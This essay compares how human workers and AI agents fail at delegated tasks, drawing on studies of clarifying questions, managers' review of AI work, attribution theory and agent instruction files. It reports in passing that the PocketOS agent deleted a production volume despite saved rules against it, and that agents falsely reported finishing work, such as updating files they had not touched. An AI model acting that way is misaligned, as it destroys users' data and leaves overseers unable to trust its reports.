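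No human teams built the sepsis program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better. It does show that agents can fail in a way long familiar from groups of people, even though agents have no fear of looking foolish in front of one another. The causes may therefore differ, but putting one member in charge would be a natural first step with either kind of team.

### Which differences remain

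People and agents do differ in what they remember between sessions, but the size of the difference depends on the product, as with Mollick's forgetful coworker. A human assistant who hears about Harlow on Tuesday will probably still know on Thursday, while an agent in a new session needs a saved note. Notes can make up for the lack of memory, but they do not ensure that the agent acts on them. PocketOS had saved its rules for the agent, and they did not prevent the deletion.

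Forgetting may even be an advantage. Hospital staff who get away with a shortcut many times may come to believe it is safe. An agent that starts afresh each day cannot grow complacent in that way, unless its notes record the shortcut as the usual method.

The evidence on false reports is less clear. About one in ten of the failures described on Reddit was an agent's false account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. The hospital studies describe something milder, since the nurses mostly said nothing about their workarounds. People also claim to have finished work that they haven't, but none of these studies compares how often people and agents do this.

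The two do differ in how a manager can guard against false reports. A manager gradually learns which assistants to believe, and an assistant who lies about finished work may lose the job. An agent faces no such risk, and its reports sound much the same whether or not they are true. But the software can record every command an agent runs, although Mittal and colleagues warn that such logs are tedious to inspect. For the client files, the manager could ignore both the log and the agent's summary and simply check that Harlow's folder is still there.

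Speed makes a difference even if agents and people make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose an assistant and an agent each have 400 folders to go through, each wrongly deletes one in 20, and the manager checks after half an hour. The assistant, who handles ten folders an hour, will have done five and most likely made no mistakes. The agent may have finished all 400 and wrongly deleted 20. The manager can correct the assistant's misunderstanding after the first wrong deletion, but can only deal with the damage the agent has already done.

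PocketOS is a less clear example of this, because a person with the same token could have deleted the volume with the same single command. But a person would probably have taken longer to find the token and work out the command, and might have reconsidered in that time.

The last difference is in learning from correction, which people do less well than managers might hope. Nurses learned to work around problems, but Tucker told the Harvard Gazette that the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures. The company commanders in Shattuck's study did not visibly understand their battalion commanders better after many months together.

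Language models have trouble using corrections even within one conversation. In one version of their experiment, Laban and colleagues added a final message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong and restated every requirement. The models improved, but still did worse than when they had the complete instruction from the start. After the session, the model loses the correction unless someone saves it or the developer uses it in training, whereas a human assistant who had deleted Harlow's folder and had to call Harlow to explain would remember the mistake without a note.

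## Fourth dispute: does "it only matches patterns" lead people to the right fix?

After Harlow's folder disappears, the manager wants to know what to change so that it doesn't happen again. An explanation helps if the manager can use it to find something to change and predict the result. This test comes from interventionist accounts of explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop. On these accounts, a cause is something that would change the outcome if someone changed it. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding up the needle wouldn't prevent the storm, so the falling barometer doesn't explain it.

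An explanation can be true and still not help. Fires need oxygen, but blaming a house fire on oxygen wouldn't help the owner, because the houses next door had oxygen too and didn't burn.

How useful an explanation is also depends on who needs it. The manager can change the request, the files the agent can read and the actions it may take. If the agent deleted the folder because its developer rewarded quick answers in post-training, the developer can change the training, but the manager can do little except choose another product.

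### Three explanations of one missing folder

The pattern explanation comes in two versions. One is the bare slogan, "it only matches patterns". The other is the more careful account that McCoy and colleagues tested, which predicts where models will do badly. With the missing-context explanation, that gives the manager three possible remedies:

| Explanation | What the manager could change | What should follow |
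|---|---|---|
| "It only matches patterns" | The worker: use a person or ordinary software | Unclear, because the agent was also matching patterns when it handled the other folders correctly |
| Models do worse when a request or its correct answer is unusual | The form of the task: break unusual instructions into familiar steps, or have the agent write a program for them | Fewer mistakes on unusual instructions, though the agent has no new facts |
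| The agent didn't know that Harlow was still a client | The information: add a list of current clients | The agent keeps Harlow's folder |

The slogan suggests one change, which is to stop using a language model. That would not have fixed the mistake, because an ordinary program that deleted every folder untouched for two years would have deleted Harlow's too.

The manager could discover that either of the other two explanations is wrong. The agent might delete the folder despite the client list, or it might handle "keep the first draft and delete the later ones" as reliably as the usual instruction.

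With an agent, the manager can check this on copies of the shared drive. Suppose the agent deletes Harlow's folder in 12 of 20 trial runs, but in only 3 of 20 after the manager adds the client list. The missing list then accounts for most of the deletions. If rewording the request reduces the deletions from 3 to 1, the manager has learned little, because a difference that small could easily be chance. Nobody can repeat this trial on the same human assistant, who would remember Harlow after the first attempt.

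### The same choice with a nurse

Supervisors of people also have to choose between explanations for poor work. *Supervisors' Responses to Employees' Poor Performance* (Blanco, 1987) reviews a two-step model that the management researchers Green and Mitchell proposed in 1979. The supervisor first decides what caused the poor work, then chooses a response. The cause may lie in the worker (ability or effort) or in the situation (a hard task or bad luck).

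Mitchell and Wood tested the first step in 1980. According to Dobbins (1983), in *The Effects of Sex of the Leader, Sex of the Subordinate*, they gave 23 nursing supervisors six written descriptions of poor performance and asked what had caused each one. The descriptions varied in the answers they gave to three questions:

| Question | Answer that points to the worker | Answer that points to the situation |
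|---|---|---|
| Does this person do badly on other tasks? | Yes | No |
| Has this person made similar mistakes before? | Yes | No |
| Do other people make this mistake? | Seldom | Often |

The supervisors blamed the worker or the situation much as the table predicts. But the descriptions gave them evidence that a busy supervisor often doesn't have. Harold Kelley, the psychologist whose theory Mitchell and Wood were testing, thought people often judge from a single observation and fill in the rest from experience.

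What people blame for a failure affects how they try to fix it. Blanco reports a study by Green and Liden in which supervisors who blamed the worker directed more of their response at that person and were more punitive. *Attribution theory in the organizational sciences* (Martinko, Harvey and Dasborough, 2010) describes two leaders with the same poor performer. One thinks people "either have it or they don't" and spends little time helping. The other blames the organisation's procedures and tries to change them.

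Supervisors may also lean towards blaming the worker. *Managerial Attribution and Response*, which tested Green and Mitchell's model on managers in India, found that they were generally biased towards causes inside the worker and preferred responses aimed at the worker. One reason a supervisor might not be neutral, Blanco suggests, is that a failure caused by inadequate training reflects on the supervisor. "It only matches patterns" appeals to the accountancy manager for a similar reason, because the manager wrote the sentence about old files and would rather not find fault with it.

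Researchers disagree about how much these explanations affect what supervisors do. Mitchell himself cautioned in 1982 that they account for only a small part of leaders' behaviour. Martinko and colleagues reply that in a sample of studies, these explanations accounted for 17% to 36% of the variation, compared with 5% to 18% for factors such as charisma and political skill. That still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Company policy can also determine the response before anyone considers the cause.

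### Where the comparison with blame fails

A supervisor who calls a nurse careless and a manager who says an agent only matches patterns both blame the worker rather than the instructions. But "careless" distinguishes one nurse from the others on the ward and gives a reason to expect more mistakes from that nurse. Every language model learned from patterns in text, so "it only matches patterns" doesn't distinguish one agent from another, much as "only human" doesn't distinguish one nurse from another.

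The third question in Mitchell and Wood's study therefore needs care when the worker is an agent. Suppose the manager gives the same files to three other agents and they all delete Harlow's folder. A supervisor reasoning as the nursing supervisors did would blame the request. But Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, so the manager should also give the request and files to a few people. If the people keep the folder, the agents probably share a weakness.

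The worker can also be at fault. GPT-4 mostly failed the keyboard cipher even though the prompt gave every letter's replacement. A manager who always blames the brief will keep adding requirements to it, but models tend to follow each requirement less well as the list grows.

The remedies also differ. A warning may make a nurse more careful, but an agent has no job to lose. However, the manager can switch to another model in an afternoon and try it on the same files, so a fault in the worker may be easier to fix when the worker is an agent.

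### What the slogan's defenders get right

People usually mean the slogan as a warning, and it can be a good one. A manager who takes it seriously won't assume that an agent understands the business because it writes well, or that it will do better next time because it apologises. Someone who expects written rules to fail, as they did at PocketOS, has a reason to remove the agent's permission to delete.

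Voloshin (2026) starts from this premise in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, a Newsweek opinion article. Voloshin, who runs a company that sells AI-integration services, describes a language model as a system that generates likely responses from patterns in human material. Voloshin complains that businesses connect agents to email and customer records, then give them commands such as "improve our marketing". In a hypothetical case, a small jeweller asks for more visibility and the agent promises large retailers more stock than the business can make.

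Voloshin wants businesses to set measurable goals and restrict what agents can access, and the article's summary adds human approval. None of these remedies depends on the premise that AI only matches patterns. A contractor told only to "improve our marketing" would need a measurable goal too. For permissions, Voloshin borrows an "intern test" from ordinary management. An intern summarising jewellery trends doesn't need the master client list or the authority to sign contracts. The jeweller would be just as likely to have the same trouble with an eager new salesperson who had never seen the workshop.

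Voloshin's explanation also relies mostly on missing context, and less on patterns than it first appears to. Voloshin argues that people normally explain context to one another and check that the other person has understood, but stop doing so with AI because they expect an oracle that already knows their business. This even suggests that users should treat the agent more like a person when they write the request.

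Two pieces of the advice do follow partly from the premise. Voloshin expects a model to reproduce the human desire to please, so advises users to ask for evidence when a model agrees with them. The manager could act on this by asking the agent to list the folders it might be wrong to delete, instead of asking whether its plan is sound. People flatter their managers too, but a human assistant who has seen a bad plan fail may have a reason to object.

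The article also recommends ordinary software for any process that fits on a flowchart with clear inputs and outputs, and AI only for tasks that need interpretation. This follows from the view that a model produces likely answers, because a fixed program always gives the same output for the same input. In the accountancy office, a program could find every folder untouched since 2019, and the agent could then judge which of those clients might come back.

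So a person can get from the slogan to sensible safeguards, but usually has to add something to it. Someone else could conclude from the same slogan that briefing an agent is pointless because it won't understand. That conclusion would be harmful, since agents did much better when Ji and colleagues named the target in full.

### Whether it stops people treating models as human

The slogan may name no particular fix, and Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI* argues that it also fails to stop people from trusting a model as they would trust a person. Its author wanted to persuade a parent, a gifted mechanic with no background in software, to stop taking ChatGPT's political opinions so seriously.

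The author found that "it's just autocomplete" didn't work, because people compare ChatGPT with the autocomplete on their phones and conclude that ChatGPT must be something more. When told "it's just pattern matching", people replied that humans match patterns too. The author concedes this is partly true, but thinks the resulting argument about definitions doesn't help anyone use a model better.

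Commoncog offers a longer explanation instead. It asks the listener to picture words as stars, with arrows between them representing their relationships. The model learns the shape of an answer from a person's list of the ten best places to visit in London. When someone asks about Bali, the model applies the same arrows to the part of the sky that contains Bali. The author says this explanation is useful but not accurate, and that many researchers would object to it.

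The parent went quiet, then began using the models differently, and the explanation also worked well on a few friends. This is weak evidence because the author chose the listeners and knew what result to hope for. The listeners also trusted the author, so any long explanation might have had some effect.

The starfield is more useful than the slogan because it includes a step the user can take, which is to give the model a set of papers. The model may then summarise them better than it would from memory. But the missing-context explanation suggests the same remedy, so users don't need the starfield to try it.

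A vivid explanation can also lead to advice that goes out of date. Commoncog's example of a bad question is asking ChatGPT for directions from an airport to a rented flat in Taipei, which it "could not possibly get right". That was a reasonable warning about a model with no map, but with an agent, the useful question is whether it has access to a map service.

### "Kevin made a mistake"

Managers can also go wrong by treating an agent too much like a colleague. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one organisation named its agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people there said Kevin had made a mistake and asked why. They could just as well have asked who had given the agent the job, or who had checked the result.

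In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested whether such labels change how carefully managers check work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later they invited the managers to an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budgets. Managers in the same role saw identical documents, but the researchers told one group that the documents were drafted with an AI tool, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the managers, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee.

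They scored each manager with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, and R is the share of real errors that the manager flagged. A manager who flags everything has a high R but a low P, so the score rewards finding errors without raising false alarms.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. In firms that already had AI agents on their charts, the results were different:

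| Managers in firms with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or 16% |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | down 7 points |
| Asked for another review, when asking could cost them money | 50% | up 22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

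The 16% is the fall in the combined score. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by members of the same team (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), reports an 18% fall in errors identified.

Managers who asked for another review earned money if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. They caught well under half on average, so asking was often the right choice, and the extra requests were not simply laziness. In a real office, though, somebody else would have to do the second review.

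The result calls for some caution. If 23% of the managers who submitted documents came from firms with agents on their charts, each label had only about 55 of them. Those firms were also larger and more often in technology, although Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern for company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI. The trial's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the three labels but doesn't mention comparing firms by their charts. The comparison may have been in the detailed analysis plan, which is not public.

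The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on their team for six months. A manager might check a new tool more closely than a worker with six months' service. But Alex, the human employee, had also been there for six months, and the managers checked Alex's documents at least as well as the tool's.

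That result complicates the lesson for the accountancy office. If thinking of the worker as a person made managers careless, they should have been careless with Alex's drafts too. Wiles and colleagues argue that an AI employee falls between the familiar categories because managers hand it some of the responsibility, as they might with a person, but nobody can discipline it or withhold its bonus. In an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then believing that Steve had made the mistake.

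Wiles's remedy is to make a particular person answerable for each agent's work. This passes the test for a useful explanation, because a firm can change who is answerable and then see whether people catch more errors. Nobody needs a view on whether agents only match patterns. Managers in the tool group read that the tool generated budgets by analysing similar reports, and those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 worked from earlier reports. The experiment varied the agent's place in the firm much more than its supposed way of thinking, so it supports calling an agent a tool but doesn't show that saying "it only matches patterns" helps.

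### What people infer from one good answer

If the agent sorts twenty folders perfectly while the manager watches, the manager may leave it to sort the other 380. That would often be sensible with a human assistant, because a person who can sort twenty folders can usually sort the next one.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of inference. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and asked them to estimate again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

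For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. It predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%). One silly mistake might therefore lower a manager's trust in an agent more than one success would raise it.

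In several cases, people who saw Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer another, which it then got wrong. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but made a basic arithmetic error. It also solved a puzzle about two football players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one.

A more capable model can perform worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user recognizes the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. The user then concludes that the second model can do any mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions. The second model gets only two thirds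 of them right, even though it can do more than the first.

The researchers then compared people's predicted confidence with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. When they weighted mistakes as a user would who wanted to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so the order matters less than how low the scores were. At that setting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would have been about 60% confident in the wrong answers, whichever model gave them.

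Vafa and colleagues compare this to how people judge one another's expertise, but they didn't ask anyone to make the same predictions about a person. The models are also old, and the survey showed people only one earlier answer at a time. A manager who has worked with an agent for months may judge it much better.

These results give the slogan's defenders a fair point, because a person who expected a model to be good and bad at the same things as people would have trusted Llama-2 with the arithmetic. The slogan helps guard against that expectation. But it doesn't help the manager choose which of the 400 folders to check, and distrusting them all equally would mean doing the job again. The predictive pattern account at least suggests where to look first, such as folders that need an unusual rule.

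### Testing the slogan on the people who use it

None of these experiments gave people the slogan and then observed what they did with it. Commoncog comes closest, with a parent and a few friends. To answer the question, researchers would need to run a trial in which office workers read one of four short notes before handing a task to an agent: the slogan alone, the predictive account, advice to supply missing context, or something irrelevant. All the workers would start with the same loosely worded request and see the agent make the same mistake. The researchers would then record what each person changed before trying again.

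The trial should record readers' second attempts as well as their opinions. Readers of the slogan might check more folders but leave the request unchanged, while readers of the advice about context might write a better request but check too little. Half of the failures should come from a missing fact and half from an instruction the agent mishandled despite having all the facts. Otherwise the trial would favour whichever explanation fit the mistake. If the slogan's readers chose the right remedy for both kinds of failure more often than readers of the irrelevant note, the slogan would be useful in the office.

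## What tests of the remedies show

Nobody seems to have run that trial, but researchers have tested many of the remedies. Most tests used only people or only models, on very different tasks. The results can show whether a remedy works for each group, but they give little evidence about which group it helps more.

### How much asking recovers

Bug reports are convenient for testing clarifying questions because researchers can remove details from a report, then run the program's tests to see whether an agent still fixes the bug. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real reports. Six models received the full report, a summary that GPT-4o wrote to leave out crucial details, or the summary and an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

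All six fixed significantly more bugs when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, up to 74% more, but still significantly fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of their full-report results, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4 recovered only 61%. Sonnet 4 fixed 41.8% of the bugs when it could ask, which implies that it fixed about 69% with the full report.

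The missing-context explanation predicts this recovery, but the shortfall has more than one possible cause, because an agent may ask for the wrong facts or lack the skill to use the right ones. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku gained almost the same amount of information from their questions, measured by how much the answers changed the task description, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for the files anyway. This looks like a routine that the new information didn't change, as the pattern explanation would predict. Qwen fixed 40% of the bugs when it had been given the locations and 48% when it hadn't, though it may have asked for locations mainly when a bug was hard.

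*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a second study by some of the same researchers, found a similar loss with a different agent. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when the researchers removed details from the reports. They then trained a small model to write questions for the agent. With the small model's help, the agent reached 36.8% on a separate set of 500 reports, or 88% of what it achieved with complete reports. GPT-5's questions worked equally well, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 per report, compared with 3.0 for the small model.

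Asking more questions often made no difference or made the results worse, perhaps because the answers filled the context window with irrelevant material. Some questions were also about things a user couldn't know. Someone reporting a bug can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not which internal error-handling step failed. The accountancy manager can say whether Harlow is still a client, but may not know how the filing software records it.

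Neither study put people in the worker's role. *Ambig-SWE* describes human developers as asking when information is missing, but it didn't measure how often they ask or how much it helps. The new accountants described earlier asked freely about technical matters but much less about other things.

### Getting an agent to ask

The agents in *Ambig-SWE* almost never asked without a prompt. The researchers therefore gave them a random mixture of summaries and full reports, with different instructions about asking. The mildest told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The strongest said that its success depended on having all the relevant details. The first percentage in each cell is for the mildest instruction and the second is for the strongest:

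| Model | Asked when it had only the summary | Asked when it had the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% → 82% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% → 90% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% → 34% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% → 6% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% → 94% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved in both respects. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek nearly stopped asking, and Qwen never asked. These models are old, but their results varied enough to give the manager a reason to test the instruction "If you aren't sure about a client, ask me" on a few sample folders before relying on it.

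*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also found that prompting worked badly. It tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables. When prompted to ask for clarification every time, the model scored 0.177 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. When another prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Many of its clarifying questions were too vague to bring out the missing fact.

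Li and colleagues then trained the model with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. If a reply raises P from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question that brings a useless reply gains nothing. The copy stays fixed so that the model can't increase its reward by changing how replies are scored. The second reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

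The researchers first trained the model on example conversations that included clarifying questions. This raised its score to 0.581, but it still never asked for clarification. After they trained it with rewards, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its score reached 0.795.

Su and Cardie blamed post-training for models' failure to ask questions, but they did not vary the rewards. Li and colleagues show that rewards can create a habit of asking in a model that had none. They don't show that rewards for quick answers had removed such a habit.

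*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit when a separate model asked questions on behalf of customer-service agents. In one comparison, the agents completed 15.4% of their tasks without this model, 14.9% with an untrained version, and 17.8% with a version trained to ask informative questions. After training, the model also asked fewer questions, 1.3 per task instead of 4.2.

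Another approach is to have one agent look for missing information and another write the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair completed 69.4% of the underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, retested this method with other models. They used 419 underspecified programming requests with a list of the questions that mattered for each. These are the shares of those questions that the agents asked:

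| Model | Prompted to ask or write code | With a separate gap-finding agent | With CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 20% | 37% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 24% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 33% | 44% |

The gap-finding agent helped only a little here. The prompted version of GPT-5.5 asked good questions (59% were on the list), but very few of them. Fang and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

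CONTRA, their own method, first lists many possible questions. For each one, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two answers consistently produce different results. Ask2Decide draws a similar distinction between facts that change the plan and matching facts that don't. In the accountancy office, an agent could draft the deletion list twice, once for each meaning of "old", and ask only if the lists differed. A human assistant could do this too, but couldn't get through forty questions this way in an afternoon.

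### Users who answer too well

Most of these tests used simulated users, which are easier to question than people. In Ask2Decide, human operators were far more likely than an ordinary simulated operator to leave out the fact that would have corrected a plan. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically.

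*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with less helpful simulated users. Some users replied vaguely or changed the subject, and others contradicted themselves, got facts wrong or refused to clarify. The models tended to answer too early and did worse as the conversations grew longer.

A simulated user that reveals the whole goal in reply to any question can also spoil training because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the model can earn its reward without learning what to ask. Their simulated user gave details only when asked specific, relevant questions.

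Recovery rates in ordinary use are therefore probably lower than those from the bug reports. A manager who replies "you know, the usual ones" has not told the agent much. A human assistant would get the same reply and have to decide whether to ask again.

### What questions do to the person who answers them

Clarifying questions can also make delegators check less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, each with three requirements. Half received an AI assistant's plan straight away, while the others first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement. The smart lock, for example, had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it personally, then produced a plan that respected the answer but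 scheduled the lock to arrive after two weeks.

| | No questions | After answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when the plan had one | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted more plans of both kinds, and the gap in acceptance between correct and faulty plans hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). They seem to have become more willing to accept plans in general, but not much worse at telling good plans from bad. Some of this extra willingness was reasonable, because the plans now fitted their preferences.

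Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a plan with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Suppose the agent asks the accountancy manager how far back "old" goes, and the manager says two years. If the agent's list then applies the two-year rule to Harlow, which the manager had said to keep, the manager may overlook the mistake because the question of age seems settled.

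A rough calculation shows how useful questions have to be to make up for this. Let f be the share of plans with a fault when the agent doesn't ask, and g the share when it does. If people accept faulty plans at the rates in the experiment, asking lets fewer faults through when

0.52g < 0.39f, or g < 0.75f

The questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the faults. Good questions about a vague request might easily do that, but polite questions about minor preferences might not.

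Zheng and colleagues did not test questions from a human assistant, but they explain their results partly with Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, which is about conversation between people. If that explanation is right, a diligent human assistant's questions could make a manager careless in the same way.

### Structured hand-offs and plan approval

Some of the best evidence for a remedy for human delegation errors comes from hospitals. The I-PASS programme gives doctors a fixed order for handing over patients: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that after nine hospitals introduced the programme, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions,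 and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. The study covered 10,740 admissions, and hand-offs took about as long as before.

The study compared each hospital before and after the change, with no control hospitals. Harm that staff could not have prevented did not fall, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But the programme also included training and observation of hand-offs, so the read-back's contribution is unknown. The result fits the missing-context explanation, because the programme mainly changes what the next doctor hears and confirms.

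The nearest equivalent for an agent is plan approval, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for permission. None of the agent studies here measured how many wrong actions this prevents, but Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well people review plans. Participants named the fault in only 38% of the faulty plans, even without any questions beforehand and with the requirements on the screen. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment caught a similar share of errors in documents.

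A hospital read-back is easier to check than a long plan, because the listener repeats only the main points and the speaker knows what they should be. The accountancy manager could similarly ask the agent to say in two or three sentences which folders it will delete, which it will keep, and what would make it stop. A missing "except Harlow" would be easier to notice there than among four hundred folder names. This version is untested on agents, and a correct restatement would not guarantee correct work, since the PocketOS agent could quote its rules accurately after breaking them.

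### Stating the purpose

The research on commanders recommends stating the purpose of a task, but Shattuck did not compare officers who had a statement of intent with officers who had none. Direct tests of this advice on models are also missing. The closest tests, such as *LHAW*, remove a type of information and measure how much worse the models do.

*Asking What Matters* estimated how much each type of information in a bug report contributed to success. It used Shapley values, which credit each type with the average difference it makes when added to different combinations of the others. Information about the error itself scored 0.183, information about how to carry out the fix 0.098, and information about what the program should do instead 0.057. The margins of error overlapped, so the order is only suggestive.

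An agent may therefore gain more from a concrete symptom than from a statement of the goal, at least when it is fixing bugs. But a goal, such as "the page should show the date", differs from a purpose, such as "because auditors need it". Purposes matter most when something unexpected happens, which is less likely when a bug has one correct fix. A fairer test would include surprises, as Shattuck's did. Researchers could tell half the agents that auditors arrive on Friday, let all of them discover a folder the auditors will want, and count how many in each group delete it. They could give the same task to human office assistants.

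Developers can also include reasons in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on documents about how Claude should act and why, which improved their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training on reasons may therefore carry over to new situations better than training on the right answers. However, these experiments concern training that shapes a model's general conduct, which is a much larger intervention than a manager adding one sentence about auditors.

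### Onboarding files

Many companies give new employees a handbook, and programmers now write something similar for agents. A file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder describes the code, the testing tools and the local conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 tasks. Compared with having no instruction file, files written by a project's developers raised success by 2.4% on average, while files written by the agents lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents' own files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

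The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a software tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for some of the extra cost. Descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri examined attempts that nearly succeeded and found mistakes of skill that the file couldn't have prevented. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it waited for the token to fail and then tried again. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a 30-point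 effect almost half the time.

One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it shows the kind of fact that belongs in such a file.

These results hardly test the missing-context explanation, even though they seem to count against it, because it predicts an improvement only when the agent lacks context. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the 138 task descriptions from less well-known projects to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification, so the agents on those tasks already knew what the delegator wanted. The scores also depended on whether the code passed its tests, so following a house style did not raise an agent's score.

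For the client files, describing the shared drive would probably add little, because the agent can look at the drive. It would be more useful to state that a client is a former client only when the account is closed, because the agent may not be able to find that rule anywhere else. Neither study gave its files to human programmers. A human newcomer might get more from an overview than an agent does, because a person takes much longer to read through thousands of files.

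### Tips, threats and politeness

A model gains nothing from an offer of money, but the offer might still work if the model had learned from its training text that people do better work for a reward. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in a later report in the series that began with *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). Offering tips or making threats generally had no significant effect on models' scores on difficult multiple-choice questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* found that politeness sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and that the direction was hard to predict.

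The missing-context explanation predicts the result for tips and threats, since neither gives the model any new facts. A crude version of the pattern explanation would have predicted an improvement. But these tests used clear questions about knowledge and reasoning. *Ambig-SWE* comes closer to testing the effect of higher stakes on an unclear request. Its strongest instruction told agents to ask questions and said that their success depended on getting the details. Some models asked more and DeepSeek asked less, but the effect of the stakes alone is unknown because the instruction also told agents to ask.

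### Remedies that suit only a model

Some remedies would be strange or insulting to use on a person. Laban and colleagues, for example, advise starting again with a single complete instruction. A manager who has corrected an agent four times can ask it to list all the requirements, correct the list, and paste it into a new session. A human assistant would also need the list but could not forget the earlier conversation.

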